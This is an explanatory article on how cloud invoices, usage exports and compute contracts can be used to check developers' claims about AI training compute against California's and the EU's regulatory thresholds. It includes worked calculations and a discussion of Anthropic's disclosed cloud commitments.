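# Cloud bills and provider statements as evidence of AI training compute

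## What a cloud bill can be asked to prove

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is a common measure of a model's scale, and lawmakers in Europe and California now use it to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. A developer can calculate the figure from its own logs, but everyone else usually has to trust the developer's figure or guess.

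Developers rent much of their hardware from cloud providers, which range from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to specialist firms that offer little besides AI chips. A provider sends its customer invoices, which usually give totals per service. A more detailed file, the usage export, lists the metered use and charges behind each invoice. A provider may also sign a statement about what it supplied to a named customer. So a second company holds records that bear on the developer's compute figure, and the practical question is how much of that figure they can support.

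Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, supplied a good test case in December 2026 by disclosing information about training compute that AI companies normally keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said the models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, and accepted that publishing the information gives up some competitive advantage.

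Because the claim is about "most" models, neither one very large exception nor a perfect set of records for one model would settle it. A checker would need a list of the year's models and a separate total for each.

### Why the power of ten matters

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model or its developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a transparency report when releasing a new one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations.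 Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds that amount is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation.

SB 53 requires a transparency report to include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A Californian developer that puts its model at 9 × 10^25 can therefore conclude that the law does not cover the model, without publishing the calculation. In the EU, by contrast, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or seems likely to, and must supply both the compute estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines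 and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

Pressure to check such sums is growing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose evidence about risk and empowers public bodies to verify it. One of the report's open questions is which companies the rules should cover. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), published by the California Governor's office, presents recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

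A total also needs a rule about which work counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training rewards good results.) The European guidelines also count the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Anthropic's figure includes the stages after the initial run, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

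*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a much wider count that includes abandoned branches and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs the final model learned from. It gives DeepSeek-V3 as a cautionary example, a Chinese model whose reported development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the stronger model that taught it. The paper recommends that developers file itemised reports that an auditor can check, and that regulators set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can be used to catch errors or fraud in the other. It notes that when a developer buys outside services, the exact compute may be unknown, but the cost is unambiguous and auditable.

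The AI Act already allows for evidence of this kind. The Commission can designate a model as equivalent to those above the compute threshold. Under Annex XIII, it is to consider training compute either as a count of operations or as "indicated by" other variables, such as estimated cost, time and energy. Cloud bills are evidence of cost and time.

### From hours to operations

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Cloud providers sell access to accelerators by time, so the natural unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator available to a customer for one hour, whether or not it is in use. For GPUs, this is called a GPU-hour.

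The laws use a different unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a single multiplication. Every accelerator has a theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, but no training run sustains it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, memory or each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the training calculation achieves, and in large runs it is commonly between a third and a half.

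The conversion is one line of multiplication:

**FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation**

The H100, an Nvidia GPU used for many recent large models, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100-hour (3,600 seconds) yields 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40, or about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP then takes about 70 million GPU-hours.

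Training compute can be estimated from the hardware used or from the model itself. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models cover the hardware-based method in part of an annex. For a standard text model, the rule of thumb for the model-based method is six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, compares the two methods and discusses the strengths and limits of both. Billing records help only with the hardware-based estimate. Because they come from a different company than the parameter and token counts do, agreement between the two estimates is some evidence that both are accurate.

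Of the formula's inputs, a bill supplies the hours and usually the type of chip. Utilisation has to come from elsewhere. So does a fact hidden inside "peak FLOP per second", namely the number format. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has twice the 16-bit peak, 1,979 TFLOP/s, and both laws count operations without regard to how many bits each one involves. (Nvidia also advertises speeds for "sparse" calculations, which skip certain zeros. These are double the ordinary ones, and a checker who copies the wrong line from the data sheet will be out by a factor of two.) The same hours can therefore stand for very different totals:

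| H100 assumption | GPU-hours to reach 10^25 | GPU-hours to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 7.0 million | 70.2 million |
| 16-bit, 100% (theoretical limit) | 2.8 million | 28.1 million |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 3.5 million | 35.1 million |
| 8-bit, 100% (theoretical limit) | 1.4 million | 14.0 million |

Outside estimates of Claude's training compute have had trouble with the number format. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models started from a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit, about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov moved to 16-bit and about 25,000 H100s' worth. This cut the estimate to a quarter, because half as many chips would each do half as many operations per hour. An invoice could have narrowed down the number of chips, but not the number format.

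### Hours paid for and hours that trained the model

The total on a cloud bill is the number of hours the customer paid for. Customers often reserve chips for months and owe the money whether or not the chips run, so they pay for many idle hours.

The number of hours the customer *used* is smaller. Where a provider charges by metered use, the usage export gives some idea of that number, though a machine can be switched on and metered while idle.

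The hours *spent on one training run* are fewer still. The same rented chips are also used for experiments, failed attempts and other models, and to serve paying users. An ordinary invoice doesn't separate these uses, but the developer's own logs could. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company keep a database of all its workloads and the GPU-hours of each. Its sample entries also give the type of work, the chip and the model. A checker with such a log could add up the entries and compare the sum with the provider's total. Providers also hold technical data on how customers use their hardware, which may be enough to tell training from other work.

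The last quantity, the *FLOP performed*, is the only one of the four that the laws mention. It is calculated from the run's hours using the formula.

A bill is thus direct evidence of hours paid for and sometimes fair evidence of hours used. It also puts a ceiling on the other two, because they cannot exceed what the customer had. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for using cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers. It observes that AI oversight often relies on self-reporting by companies with growing incentives to obfuscate, while providers hold at least billing information and basic technical data on hardware use. Under its "compute budget" approach, a checker adds up all the capacity a customer had over a period and converts it to FLOP, which gives an upper bound on any single run in that period, even if the checker doesn't know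 what the chips were doing.

The bound's usefulness depends on the customer's size. A developer that had 10 million H100-hours in total cannot have crossed 10^26 FLOP in any number format, at any utilisation, because even at the theoretical 8-bit limit that would take 14 million. No logs are needed to rule it out. A customer with 60,000 H100s for 90 days has 129.6 million GPU-hours, which at 34% utilisation in 16-bit come to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That customer could have trained one model above California's threshold, several models well below it, or none.

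Anthropic is surely in the second position. It serves a very large public, and its total capacity over a year must be far more than one run of 10^26 requires, so a checker could not confirm what Kaplan wrote from a compute budget and would need the hours for each model. Heim and colleagues noted Anthropic's ties to both Amazon and Google, so those hours would come from more than one supplier. Because the two companies' own chips have different peak speeds, the calculation needs a separate line for each type of chip.

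The bound holds only if the records cover every provider, any chips the developer owns, and the whole training period, and no calculation can make up for missing records. Coverage is the extent to which the records include all the compute a developer had access to. Some leading AI companies run their own data centres and may not invoice themselves for using them. Heim and colleagues insist that a developer should not escape oversight by classing its usage as internal.

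### A claim to check

In a hypothetical case, a developer states that it trained a model with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,384 rented H100s for 90 days in 16-bit at 40% utilisation. These figures are at least consistent with each other. 16,384 chips × 90 days × 24 hours is 35.4 million GPU-hours, which at 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP each gives 5.0 × 10^25. The developer's own total is five times the European threshold of 10^25, so whether the run crossed it is not in dispute. The run would have stayed under the threshold only if utilisation had been below 8%.

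The checker has to decide whether the records support the figure of 5.0 × 10^25 and whether the run stayed below 10^26, and the two questions require different evidence.

To support the figure, the bills should show at least 35.4 million H100-hours in the right months. If they show far fewer, either the claim is wrong or some of the chips came from another source. If they show enough, that is some evidence for the claim, but the utilisation figure still depends on the developer's statement. The same bill would be consistent with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50%.

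The invented developer's 35.4 million hours exceed the 28.1 million below which a 16-bit run could not have reached 10^26 FLOP even at full utilisation. Still, a 16-bit run would have needed 79% utilisation to cross that line, far above what large runs achieve, so a checker who accepts that the run was 16-bit can be confident it stayed below. In 8-bit, the same chips at the same 40% utilisation would have performed 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the line. That figure probably overstates a real 8-bit run, since developers tend to keep some of the work in 16-bit and to reach a smaller share of the higher peak. The checker still needs evidence of the number format, which no invoice contains.

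The developer could also have crossed the 10^26 threshold if hours are missing from the bills. In 16-bit precision at 40% utilization, it would need another 34.8 million GPU-hours, nearly the output of a second cluster of the same size over the same 90 days. That is too many to leave out by accident, but they could be on a different provider's invoices, or in a later stage of reinforcement learning under a separate contract. SB 53 would count those hours too.

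## Turning a usage export into accelerator-hours

To test the hypothetical developer's claim of 35.4 million H100-hours, the checker asks for the usage export from the developer's cloud provider and has to reduce several million rows of billing data to total hours for each chip model. The arithmetic is easy, but the usual mistakes are counting the wrong unit and counting the same hour twice. In this case, either mistake would move the result across a legal threshold.

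### From a running server to an invoice

For large training runs, cloud providers rent out whole servers, most often with eight GPUs each. When a customer requests a server, the provider assigns a machine to their account and records when the assignment starts and ends. The billing system converts that interval into a quantity, such as one server for one hour, and multiplies it by the customer's price for that product, a step that billing engineers call rating. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand servers, which customers start and stop at will, in units of seconds to hours, and reserved servers in units of days to months. The rated rows go into the usage export. At the end of the month, the provider totals them, applies taxes and credits, and issues an invoice.

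An invoice may give only a single total for all computing services, while the usage export also records the type of chip, the number of hours, the region, and the account within the company that ran the machines. *Line item details*, a page in the Amazon Web Services documentation, gives the example of a row marked `USW2-BoxUsage:m2.2xlarge`, which means a server of type m2.2xlarge running in Oregon. Other columns in the row hold the account, the quantity, and the start and end times.

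A usage export's level of detail depends partly on the customer's settings. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* describes the company's current export, in which customers choose hourly, daily or monthly rows and decide whether to list each machine separately. A checker should ask for hourly rows with machine IDs, because monthly totals can't show whether thousands of servers were running at the same time, as they must in a large training run. The checker also needs to know which account produced the file, because a company's management account exports the usage of all its member accounts, but a member account exports only its own.

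Sometimes a detailed export doesn't exist and the customer can no longer create one. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export*, when a customer first turns on the export, it includes data from the start of the previous month at the earliest, and for some storage locations only from the day it was turned on. Turning it off temporarily can leave a gap. A developer that didn't consider audits until after its training run could therefore lack a detailed file for the run without having hidden anything, and the checker would then need the provider's own records.

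None of these files explains how the provider measures usage. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that no major provider published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, although every provider must have internal systems that record it accurately. Major providers still don't seem to publish these procedures. The export documentation of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft now defines the columns at length, but it doesn't cover how the provider takes or checks the measurements.

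At least one known discrepancy is harmless here. AWS acknowledges that in one of its export formats, the column for actual usage holds the billed usage instead, which is higher when a minimum charge applies. Its examples are a 10-megabyte minimum for a database query and a 10-minute minimum for a data-cataloguing tool. A few extra minutes would barely change the total for a 90-day run. Tampering is a more serious worry, because a developer could edit its own copy of an export. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing data that providers collect, so the checker may want the provider to confirm the file.

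### A common format, with gaps

Each large provider uses its own column names. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing cloud spending, maintains a common format called FOCUS, defined in its *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026). The current version, 1.4, was ratified on June 4, 2026 (Alpay and Cowsert, *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*, 2026), and version 1.5 is in development.

These are the main columns that a checker needs:

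| Content | FOCUS | AWS (CUR 2.0) | Google Cloud (detailed export) | Azure (Microsoft's own format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | `ConsumedQuantity` | `line_item_usage_amount` | `usage.amount` | `Quantity` |
| Unit | `ConsumedUnit` | `pricing_unit` | `usage.unit` | `UnitOfMeasure` |
| Product code | `SkuId` | `line_item_product_code` and `line_item_usage_type` | `sku.id` | `MeterId` |
| Individual machine | `ResourceId` | `line_item_resource_id` | `resource.name` | `ResourceId` |
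| Charge category | `ChargeCategory` | `line_item_line_item_type` | `cost_type` | `ChargeType` |
| Reservation status | `CapacityReservationStatus` | `capacity_reservation_capacity_reservation_status` | inside `system_labels` | no separate column |

Providers adopt new versions more slowly than the Foundation publishes them. AWS made its FOCUS 1.2 export generally available in December 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025). Microsoft documents a preview of version 1.2 for Azure and rates it 94% conformant.

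The missing 6% includes reservation status and hardware details, which Azure's FOCUS file leaves out of its standard columns. Microsoft explains how to recover both from another column. For customers with an Enterprise Agreement, a type of contract for large organisations, the file also lacks the invoice number. Microsoft offers no workaround for this, so a checker can match the export to the invoices only by billing period and total.

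Specialist GPU clouds have also adopted the FOCUS billing format. Nebius, one such provider, says in *FinOps efficiency for AI workloads with FOCUS-compliant billing data* that its export lists used and unused consumption by the hour, down to specific virtual machines. Nebius' *FOCUS fields* lists hardware details but no invoice number or reservation status.

Version 1.4 adds an Invoice Detail file whose lines match the usage rows, so a customer or auditor can trace a sum on the invoice back to the servers behind it. Alpay and Cowsert present it as a way to catch invoice errors before payment. A checker can also use it to look for gaps in the usage export, because an export with missing rows will often add up to less than the invoice.

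CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute is hard to audit without an accounting standard, and that standardised usage reports from providers would help. FOCUS is now such a standard for billing, but it was never meant to measure training. It has no column for FLOP, and a checker still has to work out which chips were in the servers.

### From server-hours to GPU-hours

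The checker first selects the rows for accelerators. Searching under one service name can miss some of them. On AWS, for example, ordinary servers appear under Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), while training on SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service, has its own product code. It is better to list every distinct product in the export and go through the list by hand, which is tedious but necessary only once per provider.

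Next, the checker matches each server type with the number and model of its chips. On AWS, a p5.48xlarge has eight H100s, but a p5.4xlarge has one, so the first part of the name isn't enough. FOCUS has a column for this information. The FinOps Foundation's *SKU Price Details* defines a `GpuCount`, the number of GPUs for one pricing unit, and an `InstanceType`, the common name of the server. But the standard list has no entry for the GPU's model, and a provider may leave the whole column empty, so the checker has to get the model from the provider's public specifications. Even "H100" covers several versions. The peak of 989 TFLOP/s used earlier applies to the version in large eight-GPU servers, and the others are slower.

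The developer's export shows 2,560 eight-GPU servers over the 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

**2,560 servers × 2,160 hours = 5,529,600 server-hours**

**5,529,600 server-hours × 8 GPUs = 44,236,800 GPU-hours**

This is about 44.2 million GPU-hours, 8.8 million more than the 35.4 million in the developer's claim, so the provider supplied enough hours for the run. The extra hours are equivalent to 512 servers for the whole period, and could have been used for other work or gone unused.

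A checker who forgot to multiply by eight would find 5.5 million GPU-hours, less than a sixth of what the developer claimed, and might accuse it of inventing most of its training run. The mistake is easy to make because an export may give the unit only as "hours".

Multiplying by eight can also be a mistake, because the provider may already have counted each GPU. Google Cloud usually charges for GPUs separately from the processors and memory of the same server, and the quantity in a GPU row then counts GPUs. Multiplying it by eight would turn the developer's 44.2 million GPU-hours into 354 million.

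The time unit also needs checking. Google's export has one pair of columns for usage in a base unit (typically seconds for computing time) and another for usage in the price list's unit. A quantity in seconds is 3,600 times the number of hours. In an example from Microsoft, the price is for a block of 100 hours, so 24 hours of use appear as a pricing quantity of 0.24. In those units, the developer's 5,529,600 server-hours would be 55,296.

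The checker can catch all of these errors by dividing the final total by the length of the period. A total of 44.2 million GPU-hours over 2,160 hours means about 20,480 GPUs running continuously, which matches 2,560 servers with eight GPUs each. A result of 2,560 or 163,840 GPUs would mean that the multiplication by eight had been left out or done twice.

### Counting each hour once

Customers often pay for servers in advance to get a discount. The export may then have one row for the purchase and more rows for the hours it covers. Both kinds of row can include quantities, but they refer to the same machines.

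If the developer had bought all its server time this way, the purchase row could show 5,529,600 server-hours, and the rows for the hours it covers, busy or idle, would add up to the same number. A checker who added everything together would get 88.5 million GPU-hours. Here are the correct count and two wrong ones, converted to FLOP as though every hour had gone into a 16-bit training run at 40% utilisation:

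| Reading of the export | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Server-hours taken for GPU-hours | 5.5 million | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Correct count | 44.2 million | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Purchase added to the hours it covers | 88.5 million | 1.26 × 10^26 |

The first mistake puts the developer below the European threshold of 10^25, and the other puts it above California's 10^26.

To avoid the double count, the checker keeps the usage rows and removes purchase fees, taxes, refunds and credits. AWS's *Column Definitions* treats three types of row as running usage: `Usage`, `DiscountedUsage` and `SavingsPlanCoveredUsage`. The other types are payments or adjustments to payments.

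This filter still lets through one kind of duplicate. AWS customers can reserve capacity, so that AWS holds servers ready for them. AWS's *Monitoring your On-Demand capacity reservations* gives the example of a customer who reserves ten servers and uses two in a given hour. The export has a `Reservation` row with a quantity of 10, a `BoxUsage` row with 2, and an `UnusedBox` row with 8. Adding them gives 20 server-hours, but the correct total is 10. Used and unused hours always add up to the reserved hours, so summing all the rows gives twice the correct total, however many of the servers were used.

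According to AWS (2025), the export has been able to label these rows as Reserved, Used or Unused since November 2025, including rows for the blocks of GPU capacity that AWS sells for machine learning. The labels appear only if the customer includes reservation data in the export. With these labels, the checker can add the Used and Unused rows to get the hours supplied, leaving out the Reserved rows, or add only the Used rows to get the hours in which the customer had servers running.

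The checker should delete the `Reservation` rows, which have a price of zero, but not every row with zero cost. According to AWS's *Understanding your reservation line items*, usage covered by a prepaid discount also has a cost of zero, because the customer has paid for it in the fee rows. Deleting those usage rows would remove real server-hours, perhaps most of them. It also wouldn't change the total cost, so comparing the export with the invoice won't catch a developer who has deliberately removed them. The checker can instead compare the fee rows with the hours they should cover.

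The FOCUS format partly protects against this. The FinOps Foundation's *Consumed Quantity* requires the `ConsumedQuantity` column to be empty on purchase, tax and credit rows, so a checker who sums it can't count a purchase along with its usage. The column is also empty for the unused part of a discount commitment, so the sum doesn't cover everything the customer paid for. `PricingQuantity` is the wrong column to sum because it need not be empty on purchase rows.

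A checker can also introduce duplicates when handling the file. Google's export attaches credits to the usage row, and a database query that gives each credit its own row can repeat the usage hours once per credit. AWS has an option that adds rows dividing a server's cost between the separate programs on it, so several rows can refer to the same server.

### Corrections that arrive late

Providers revise their billing data, and a 90-day run spans at least three monthly bills, so an export from the last day of training is provisional. On AWS, the invoice number stays blank until the report is final, generally after the 6th or 7th of the following month. AWS may still update a final report to add a credit or refund. It is sensible to wait for the final invoice, take a fresh export some weeks later, and compare it with the invoice.

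Most of these changes affect only the money, but some affect the hours. When Google Cloud corrects a usage error, it can cancel the original row and issue a new one. If a row listed 24 server-hours and the right figure was 20, the file might contain rows for 24, −24 and 20, which add up to 20. A checker who deleted the negative row as a refund would get 44. The checker therefore has to include usage corrections in the sum but exclude goodwill credits and refunds. Google's `adjustment_info.type` column shows which kind of adjustment each row is.

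FOCUS marks correction rows in the `ChargeClass` column but allows their consumed quantity to be empty. A correction with no quantity changes the customer's cost without changing the hours in the file, so the checker would have to ask the provider whether the servers had run. Alpay and Cowsert note that before version 1.4 the format had no standard way to tell how a provider presented its corrections, so exports in version 1.2 need particular care.

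The checker should select rows by time of use, because usage may be invoiced in a different month. AWS records times in UTC, with inclusive start times and exclusive end times, so consecutive hourly rows do not overlap. Once the corrections are in, the checker adds up the hours separately for each chip model, because peak speeds differ so much. A TPU v4, an older Google chip, has a 16-bit peak of 275 TFLOP/s, less than a third of an H100's.

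### TPUs, Trainium and managed training

Google groups TPUs into slices. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, a small slice generally corresponds to one virtual machine and a larger one to several connected machines. Google has quoted TPU prices per chip-hour but displayed the bill in machine-hours. For instance, a TPU v4 machine with four chips appeared at $12.88 an hour, or $3.22 per chip. Reading its machine-hours as chip-hours would give a quarter of the true chip-hours.

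The meaning of the number in a TPU slice's name also depends on the generation. For v4 it is the number of processor cores, and each chip has two, so a "v4-512" slice has 256 chips. For v6e it is the number of chips, so a "v6e-256" slice also has 256. Applying the same rule to both would make one of the chip counts wrong by a factor of two.

A bill could also list a TPU alongside the ordinary machine that controlled it. An old version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* describes a researcher who runs both for 10 hours and pays $0.95 for the machine and $45 for the TPU. The bill has two rows of 10 hours each, but only the TPU row counts towards training compute.

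AWS bills for Trainium by the server. A trn2.48xlarge server has 16 Trainium2 chips, twice as many as a typical GPU server, so one server-hour is 16 accelerator-hours. Those chips have 128 cores in total, and the developer's logs might count core-hours. The logs would then show 128 hours for every hour on the bill, even though both record the same usage.

Managed training services run jobs for customers but often still charge for machine time. Google Cloud's *Gemini platform pricing* lists hourly prices for the machines in a training job, separate hourly prices for any attached accelerators, and a management fee. One hour of training could therefore produce several rows, each with a duration, and the checker should count only the accelerator rows. Google's list of services that have machine-level detail in the export includes its ordinary servers but no managed training service, so it may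 be impossible to tell which machines ran the job.

Other services charge by the amount of text a model processes in training, so their bills don't list hours. The provider would have to supply the machine time from its own logs. This pricing is more common for small adjustments to an existing model than for a run as large as the developer's.

### Clusters without hourly meters

The largest customers may lease a whole cluster under a private contract for a fixed monthly fee. The provider then doesn't need to meter each hour for billing, and the export may contain only three rows recording the lease. The procedure above can't calculate accelerator-hours from such an export.

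The checker can still calculate the hours supplied from the number of servers and the dates the customer had them. The contract should give the planned figures. But big clusters often open in stages, so the checker also needs delivery and acceptance records, which show when the provider handed over each group of servers and when the customer agreed that they worked. Records of long outages would help too.

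If the developer had leased its 2,560 servers this way, we would again calculate 44.2 million GPU-hours from the contract. If half of the servers had arrived 30 days late, the true figure would be 7.4 million lower, or 36.9 million. That would still be barely enough for the claimed run, and the monthly charge might have been the same either way.

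## Reserved capacity and minimum-spend contracts

The developer paid for the 44.2 million GPU-hours in its export. AI developers buy capacity well ahead, often before they know how much they will need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will produce, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the capacity a developer pays for may therefore go unused, and how likely a checker is to see this depends on the kind of contract.

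### Four kinds of commitment

A **discount commitment** is a promise to buy a certain amount of computing in return for lower prices. AWS sells one version as a Savings Plan, in which the customer promises to spend a set amount per hour for one or three years. The provider doesn't set any machines aside. The customer owes the promised amount even for an hour in which it runs nothing, and it pays the normal price for any use beyond the commitment. A checker can therefore learn almost nothing from the contract alone about how many hours of computing the customer used.

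Under a **capacity reservation**, the provider holds a stated number of machines for one customer and charges for them whether or not they run. Multiplying the number of machines by the length of the reservation gives the maximum machine-hours the customer could have used under it. The minimum is zero, because the customer may not have run any of the machines.

A **minimum-spend commitment** is a promise to pay a provider at least a set sum over a term. If a customer promises $100 million but buys only $70 million of services, it pays the other $30 million as a shortfall charge and gets no computing for it. A checker who divided the full $100 million by the hourly price would overstate the hours by 43%. The same calculation would understate the hours if the customer spent more than the minimum.

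A lease of a whole cluster for a flat monthly fee, like a reservation, sets an upper bound on the compute the cluster could have supplied, counted from the delivery dates, but there may be no hourly record of how much of the cluster the customer used.

| Arrangement | Fewest hours used, from the contract alone | Most hours used, from the contract alone | Does the export show idle machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
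| Discount commitment | Zero | No limit | No, because the provider holds none |
| Capacity reservation | Zero | Reserved accelerators × hours | Usually, in separate rows |
| Minimum-spend commitment | Zero | No limit | No, only a possible shortfall charge |
| Cluster lease | Zero | Delivered accelerators × hours | Often not |

No contract can raise the lower bound on training compute above zero, because that requires a record of use, such as the billing export or the developer's own logs.

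A customer can have several of these arrangements at once. A developer might commit to spending $1 billion with a provider over five years, reserve 2,560 servers as part of that spending, and get a discount on them too. A checker who added up the three agreements would count the same server-hours three times. The checker can avoid this by using only the reservation, since the other two don't limit the hours.

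### Idle hours in the export

The hypothetical developer held its 2,560 servers under a capacity reservation, and its export separates the hours like this:

| Status | Server-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 5,529,600 | 44.2 million |
| Used | 5,100,000 | 40.8 million |
| Unused | 429,600 | 3.4 million |

So the developer left about 8% of its reserved hours idle. The 40.8 million hours on running servers are still more than the 35.4 million it claims for its training run. If all 40.8 million had gone into one 16-bit run at 40% utilisation, they would have produced 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 6.3 × 10^25 for the full reservation. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold, and both would be above it in 8-bit at the same utilisation, so removing the idle hours makes little difference to whether the run could have crossed it.

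The timing of the unused hours matters more than their total. If they were spread evenly, about 199 servers were idle at any time, perhaps as spares in case others failed. That would leave 2,361 running, and the claimed run needed only 2,048. But the whole cluster standing idle for a week would also account for the 3.4 million unused GPU-hours. A run on 16,384 GPUs would then have had 83 days instead of 90, or 32.6 million GPU-hours, and the developer would have needed 43% utilisation to reach its stated total. Monthly totals could be identical in the two cases, but hourly rows would show which one occurred.

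The checker also has to make sure "unused" refers to machines. The FOCUS billing format has one status column for capacity reservations and another for discount commitments. In the discount column, "Unused" means the customer fell short of the spending or usage it had committed to. Subtracting those amounts from the reserved hours would remove server time that the customer may actually have used.

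Under a flat-fee lease, the developer would still have paid for the 3.4 million idle hours, but the bill would not list them separately. The checker would know only that the developer used at most 44.2 million GPU-hours.

Even the 40.8 million "used" hours include idle time, because the provider meters a server whenever it is switched on. Large training runs spread one calculation over thousands of chips, so when one chip fails, the others often wait while engineers restart the run from its last saved state.

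A checker can easily subtract those stoppages twice. If the developer measured its 40% utilisation over the full 90 days, the figure already includes them, so the checker should take stopped time off the hours only if utilisation was measured while the run was making progress. If the run was stopped for 5% of the 90 days, that subtraction lowers the estimate from 5.0 × 10^25 to about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference is small here, but a checker should ask how the developer measured utilisation.

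### What Anthropic owes whatever it uses

Contracts of this size are normally secret, but Anthropic had to describe some of its own when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, on October 26, and had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that receives these filings, doesn't vouch for their accuracy. But investors can sue over false statements in them, so the filings are better evidence than a press release.

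Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", as Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. (All three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic.) Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out the amounts from the November 2 amendment:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic uses less | How Anthropic can leave |
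|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference | Serious breach by Google that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference | Serious breach by Amazon that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It still owes the minimum | Serious breach by Microsoft, or, for part of the deal, capacity not delivered |

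A few details changed between filings. Zinner, working from the October version, put the Google minimum at about $114.5 billion and the end of the Microsoft agreement at May 2033. Anthropic and Google kept amending their agreement through October, which may explain the larger Google minimum. Zinner also noted that the shortfall payments to Google and Amazon are subject to adjustments and exceptions.

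These large sums don't measure how much training Anthropic does, because it owes them whether the chips train models, serve customers or stand idle.

A checker also can't assume that the money is spread evenly over time. Sean calculates averages of about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon, or $6.9 billion a quarter combined. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure cost in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, and that about $5 billion of compute in that quarter came under short-term commitments. If the $5 billion is part of the total, as seems likely, less than $5 billion was left for everything else, so spending under the long contracts was probably still far below its average rate.

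Anthropic may leave little capacity idle. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A company that buys cautiously and then spends billions on short-term capacity is probably short of chips. But this is an inference from incentives, and a checker would still want the usage records.

### Announced, owed and delivered

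Reporters who read the same October filing arrived at very different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments on November 2, and $900.9 billion on November 10.

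The totals differ partly because they include different things. Forlini's range includes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic leaves this out of its table of contractual obligations because the amount depends on deployment and price. The larger totals also include leases for data centres that Anthropic plans to run with partners.

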